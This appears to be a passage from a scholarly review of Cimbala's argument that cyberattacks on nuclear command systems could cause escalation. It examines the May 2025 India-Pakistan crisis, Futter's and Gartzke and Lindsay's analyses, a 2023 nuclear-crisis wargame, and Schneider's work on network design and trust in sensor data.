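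Cimbala's examples of "catalytic" war, meaning war provoked by outsiders, do not quite fit the label. In one, hackers join a Korean war, and in another, Serbian or Baltic hackers join a clash between Russia and Georgia. The fighting has already started in both cases, so the hackers could make it worse but could hardly cause it. His other leak scenario, "GorbyLeaks", is set during the failed Moscow coup of August 1991 and concerns a struggle inside one nuclear power.

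Cimbala's underlying worry is stronger than his examples. Pytlak's *India-Pakistan Cyber Skirmishes and the Challenge of Attribution* describes a 2019 cyberattack on India's Kudankulam nuclear power plant that some analysts blamed on Pakistan, while security firms traced it to a North Korean group. It also describes how a Russian group, Turla, took over the network of a Pakistan-based group to spy on Indian military systems, which made Pakistan look responsible. Pytlak reports no confrontation resulting from either incident, but outsiders, or people posing as someone else, have already been active in the India-Pakistan rivalry.

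### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Both sides then launched drone and missile attacks until a ceasefire on 10 May. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), it was only the third time that two nuclear states had fought each other directly in serious, deadly hostilities. With so few cases to draw on, Cimbala unsurprisingly had none that fitted.

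The documented cyberattacks were minor. Pytlak cites Pakistani media reports that the military's cyber wing had disrupted a communications network in India, mainly affecting power distribution and government websites. Hackers sympathetic to India leaked data from Pakistan's tax authority. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, judged most of the attacks on India symbolic and said they rarely damaged critical infrastructure. One group claimed to have stolen 10 gigabytes of data from an Indian defense institute and a military engineering service, but the institute denied it. The policy website South Asian Voices describes limited probing that fell short of sophisticated operations, and discusses attacks on nuclear command as a possibility in a future crisis.

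There is also no good evidence that hacking drove the escalation in the May 2025 India-Pakistan crisis. The Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* lists cyber operations beside air strikes, missiles and drones, but the important steps in the Stimson Center's chronology were all physical attacks. For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) drew on 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former military personnel. She concluded that the escalation was mainly deliberate, and that both sides thought they could control it and saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first. Cimbala's argument, by contrast, is mostly about unintended escalation.

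The crisis provides more evidence for Cimbala's argument if "information warfare" includes propaganda and lies, as his definition allows. Pakistan appears to have sent drones against India on the night of 7 May but publicly denied it. When India attacked Pakistani air-defense sites the next morning, it thought it was retaliating in kind, while the Pakistani public saw a new and unprovoked attack. Some members of the Pakistani elite complained privately that their government should already have hit back, so the denial had added to the pressure on the government. False reports also spread on social media that India had struck a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak, which the Indian Air Force denied.

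The attack that came closest to Pakistan's nuclear command was a missile strike. Early on 10 May, India hit the Nur Khan airbase, which is in the same military district as the division that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations but more than a kilometer from its offices. Indian media later reported intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared its command systems would be attacked next. These reports deserve caution because they rely on Indian intelligence. If they are accurate, Pakistan felt the same fear that Cimbala expects a cyberattack to produce.

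The two armies agreed to a ceasefire over their military hotline that evening, after diplomacy in which the United States played a large part. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks that Indian and Pakistani leaders have contained escalation "rather adeptly" once the initial violence is over. McClafferty is less comfortable, because each side came away believing it had controlled events and may take bigger risks next time. The hotline still worked when the armies needed it, and there is no sign that anyone had tried to cut it, whereas Cimbala's warning concerns a crisis in which someone does.

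## How later scholarship revised and tested the argument, 2012 to 2026

Later researchers have had no suitable real crisis to study, so they have examined what an attacker could do to a nuclear command system and how leaders might react. Their work supports Cimbala's conclusion that such attacks are dangerous more strongly than it supports his reasons. Much of it cites other versions of his argument instead of the 2011 article.

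### Cimbala's own revisions

Cimbala kept returning to the subject but changed the crisis argument itself very little. In *Chasing Its Tail* (2012), he examined how far the United States and Russia could cut their arsenals. He calculated that if each deployed 1,000 long-range warheads, put its forces on alert and absorbed an attack, each would still have more than 360 warheads to retaliate with. He suggested aiming them at the enemy's infrastructure and information systems, including parts of its warning and command networks, instead of its cities. This is hard to reconcile with his 2011 warning about blinding a nuclear opponent, although the blinding would now come in retaliation. He admitted that such plans might tempt a frightened state to strike first, and that wrecked communications could make the war harder to end. In 2014 he added that smaller arsenals made the combination of cyber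 and nuclear attack "more alarming", which complicates his earlier case for cuts. He wrote on the theme again in 2017 and 2018, by then using "information warfare" and "cyberwar" interchangeably. In 2022 he still expected misperceptions, faulty communications and hasty judgments, which are close to the disruptions he had listed in 1999. In *Nuclear Crisis Management for the Information Age*, a chapter with a somewhat different emphasis, Cimbala and Adam Lowther describe nuclear deterrence as itself an information operation, and they worry that technology for finding and hitting targets faster leaves people with less understanding of the consequences.

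### How an attacker might get in

*Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2016), by Andrew Futter, a British scholar of nuclear strategy, provides much of the technical detail that Cimbala left out. Futter separates "disabling" attacks, which stop weapons or communications from working, from "enabling" attacks, which help to cause a launch. He expects states to try mainly to disable each other's forces, while terrorists would have more reason to provoke a launch. The distinction is useful, but a disabling attack could also help to cause a launch, because NORAD is ready to treat a sensor outage in a crisis as a sign of attack.

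Nuclear command systems are probably not connected to the internet, but Futter describes other ways to compromise them. An attacker could tamper with components before delivery, recruit an insider, or rely on an employee to plug in an infected USB drive, which is probably how Stuxnet reached the Iranian plant at Natanz. Futter also discusses Israel's 2007 air raid on a suspected nuclear site in Syria, in which the Israelis reportedly broke into the Syrian air-defense network and manipulated its sensors so that the operators never saw the aircraft. How they did it remains unclear. If the reports are right, the raid is a better precedent than Stuxnet for the corrupted warning data that Cimbala describes, although the radars belonged to a country with no nuclear weapons.

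Futter also argues that hackers could deliberately cause the kind of false warning that has already happened by accident. In 1979 a technician at NORAD loaded a training tape that made it look as if a Soviet attack had begun, and in 1980 a faulty processor twice produced false warnings. People caught the errors each time. An attacker would have to produce a similar error and also keep the staff from finding it, which is much harder.

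Futter judges overall that cyber threats complicate nuclear command "rather than fundamentally transforming" it. He is not entirely consistent, since he writes in his conclusion that they both exacerbate and transform existing tensions. His evidence better supports the first claim. Nuclear weapons have always had to work when leaders order their use and never otherwise, and measures that help with one of these aims often hurt the other. Hackers have new ways to exploit this existing conflict.

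His account of crises builds on Cimbala's list of disruptions and adds the fear of a surprise attack. He credits Cimbala's 2012 book, *Nuclear Weapons in the Information Age*, but does not cite the 2011 article. He also offers practical advice, which the article lacks. He recommends keeping nuclear command systems simple and separate from conventional ones, considering lower alert levels, and seeking agreements between states not to attack each other's command systems.

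### The problem of secrecy

The most important theoretical addition was *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016) by Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, political scientists who are generally skeptical about cyberwar but make an exception for attacks on nuclear command. A state can reveal its nuclear missiles without making them much less useful, because the enemy has no good defense against them. If it reveals a cyber exploit, a way to attack a weakness in someone else's system, the victim can usually fix the weakness. So the attacker has to keep the exploit secret, and the victim goes on relying on a deterrent that may no longer work.

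Their argument draws on bargaining theory, in which states may fight because they disagree about who would win. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not theirs, that a disputed territory is worth 1 to state A, that A has a 50% chance of winning a war over it, and that A's losses from the war would be 5. Fighting is worth 0.5 − 5 = −4.5 to A, so A should back down. State B can make the same calculation, so it sees no reason to concede anything.

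Now suppose A secretly disables most of B's nuclear forces. A puts its chance of winning at 90% and its losses at 0.2, so fighting is worth 0.7 to A. B still thinks it is worth −4.5 to A and still refuses to concede. A could tell B what it has done, but B would then repair the damage and the value would return to −4.5.

This only leads to war if A trusts its exploit. With these numbers, A should still back down if it thinks the exploit has more than about a 13% chance of failing. If A's loss from a nuclear war is 50 instead of 5, the limit is about 1.4%. A has to be nearly certain that the exploit will work, so overconfidence matters a great deal.

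Gartzke and Lindsay cite the 2011 article twice, both times as work on inadvertent escalation. They associate Cimbala with cases where the victim discovers an attack, cannot repair the damage, and feels pressure to use its weapons before losing them. They find this plausible, but point out that a government might instead compromise when it learns it is weaker than it thought. They think an undetected attack is more dangerous because the victim has no reason to become more cautious. This is a fair criticism of Cimbala's claims about panic, but he also considered undetected attacks. In his example of a worm that changes "resolve" to "yield", neither side knows that anyone has altered the message.

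Gartzke and Lindsay also undermine Cimbala's exception for weak opponents with few or no nuclear weapons. They consider a confrontation between a strong cyber power and a weak nuclear state, such as the United States and North Korea, to be the most dangerous kind. The stronger side is better able to break in and can hope to destroy a small arsenal, while the weaker side is less likely to notice the intrusion.

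Some evidence suggests that governments have considered such attacks. Gartzke and Lindsay describe an alleged Cold War program, CANOPY WING, known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. It included plans to use computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. They think the program was meant to support a first strike, which is a very different aim from managing a crisis.

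### The 2023 wargame

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested how people behave when nuclear command systems are open to attack. They ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, online and in places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. The players ranged from students to a former head of state, and about 16% said they had nuclear expertise.

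Each team acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which was disputing a border region with "Other State", an equally strong nuclear neighbor. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in the region and claimed the territory. In the second, Other State invaded and mobilized its nuclear forces, and players learned that it was considering using them first.

The researchers randomly assigned each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. An exploit would probably stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons, for an unknown length of time. A vulnerability meant that Other State had the same kind of exploit against the team.

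| | Exploit only | Both | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used nuclear weapons, first scenario | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages represent few teams. If the groups were about equal in size, 21% is roughly six teams and 11% is roughly three, so the gap between those two groups could easily be due to chance, as could the differences in alerts. But if exploits made no difference, the chance that every team that used nuclear weapons had an exploit would be well under 1%.

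Players with an exploit were eager to use it. In the second scenario, 82% of the exploit-only teams and 92% of the teams with both attacked Other State's command system. The reason they gave most often was to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also thought a cyberattack was less escalatory than the alternatives because it was covert. In their written plans for that scenario, 43 teams described attacks on Other State's nuclear forces, and all but four of them included a cyberattack on its command system.

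The players were also overconfident. The researchers described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same uncertain terms, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans for the second scenario anyway. A few teams showed the caution that Cimbala recommends. One left Other State's command system alone "to avoid unintended effects".

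Vulnerability mostly had the opposite effect. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some said this was because they doubted their weapons would work, which makes the percentages less comforting.

Some vulnerable teams tried to ensure they could still retaliate. One planned to let lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons in response to either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could have started a nuclear war. The team also planned to tell Other State about this rule. Others proposed automated launch or a "dead hand".

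The results count against Cimbala's claim that leaders who fear losing control of their weapons will panic and use them first. The vulnerable teams knew that they might lose the ability to launch, and Other State was openly considering a first strike, but no team that had only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons. The results support his worry about predelegation, but they also suggest that he paid too little attention to the attacker, who was more dangerous in this game than the victim. Schneider and colleagues cite two other Cimbala papers, from 1999 and 2017, but not the 2011 article.

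The game did not test Cimbala's argument about corrupted signals. Teams faced no live opponent who could misread their signals, and the vulnerability threatened their ability to launch, not the accuracy of their information. No team had to decide within minutes whether an alarm was real. People discussing an imaginary invasion may also panic less than leaders who think their families are about to die.

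The game also tested only half of Gartzke and Lindsay's argument. The confident attackers behaved much as Gartzke and Lindsay had feared. But every vulnerable team knew about its vulnerability, so the game couldn't test whether a government would keep escalating because it didn't know that its deterrent had failed.

### Networks and trust in data

Jacquelyn Schneider, who led the wargame study, later examined which parts of a nuclear command system would be most dangerous to attack. Her *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) cites the 2011 article among works predicting that cyber operations will cause deliberate escalation, because a state that fears losing its ability to retaliate may strike first.

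That label fits only part of the article. Cimbala warns that leaders may act before they lose their military options, and such a launch would be deliberate. But much of the article concerns false alarms, altered messages and misread intentions, which is why Gartzke and Lindsay cite it under inadvertent escalation. The two labels partly overlap, because leaders who order a strike in the mistaken belief that an attack is coming have chosen to launch, even though the other side never meant to provoke them. Schneider also cites one of Cimbala's 1999 papers under both inadvertent and accidental nuclear use, so his work appears under all three of her routes to nuclear war.

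Schneider argues that the danger depends on how a state builds its network. A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but an attacker who disables one hub may cripple the whole system. If the hubs serve only nuclear forces, the attacker also knows exactly what it is hitting, and she thinks this creates the strongest temptation to launch a deliberate first strike.

If the hubs also serve conventional forces, inadvertent escalation becomes the main risk. She draws on James Acton, who argues that countries fighting a conventional war would have good reasons to attack command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The victim might then conclude that its nuclear weapons were the real target. A network with many small parts is harder to cripple, but if it mixes nuclear and conventional functions, its complexity makes accidents more likely. The safest design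 has many small parts and is separate from conventional systems, but it is also the most expensive and least efficient.

On this account, blinding a warning satellite, one of the attacks discussed since Cimbala's article, has become less worrying for the United States. The country once relied on a few such satellites but now combines data from many sensors, so an attacker would have to fool or disable a large share of them at once. The weak points are the centers that process the data.

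Those centers increasingly use AI to combine and analyze sensor data. Schneider thinks this can help because the software can discard bad readings and keep the warning picture usable when some sensors fail. But operators may not understand how the software reaches its results. If they discover that someone has manipulated even a small part of the data, they may stop trusting all of it.

Schneider concludes that attacks on trust in data are the most dangerous, because they are more likely to succeed than attacks that shut down a command center or sabotage weapons. This is close to Cimbala's original concern about false or confusing information, but she bases it on theory, and the wargame did not test it. She notes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they suspect a cyber problem, so operators who distrust their screens might refuse to launch.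 Her argument is more convincing when fear of cyberattack has already led a state to raise its alert level and delegate launch authority, because a confused officer could then do much more harm.

### Evidence that cyberattacks rarely escalate

Schneider also reviews contrary evidence from large datasets of cyber incidents, studies of hacking during conventional wars, wargames, and surveys about how people would respond to attacks. Researchers have generally found that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises, and that they sometimes calm a crisis by giving leaders an option short of force.

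They disagree about why. Lindsay and Gartzke emphasize that most cyberattacks do little physical damage. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue that exploits are too hard to build and maintain to be good tools of coercion. Sarah Kreps and Schneider suggest that hacking provokes less emotion than more visible attacks. Joseph Nye and Lindsay argue that states have a reason to hold back because civilian and military systems depend on each other.

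There is at least one contrary example. In a 2013 Israeli wargame, mentioned by Futter and by Gartzke and Lindsay, cyberattacks in a regional conflict brought the United States and Russia close to war. But a single game is weak evidence beside a whole body of research.

This research is a serious problem for the broadest version of Cimbala's argument. He defined information warfare widely enough to include attacks on power grids and banks, and states have experienced many cyberattacks of that general kind without going to war. The research is much weaker evidence about attacks on nuclear command during a crisis, because no such attacks are known. Governments may have avoided those targets because they thought them too dangerous, in which case the peaceful record partly reflects their caution. In the wargame, most teams with an exploit used it once the crisis became serious, which gives some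 reason to doubt that this caution would last.
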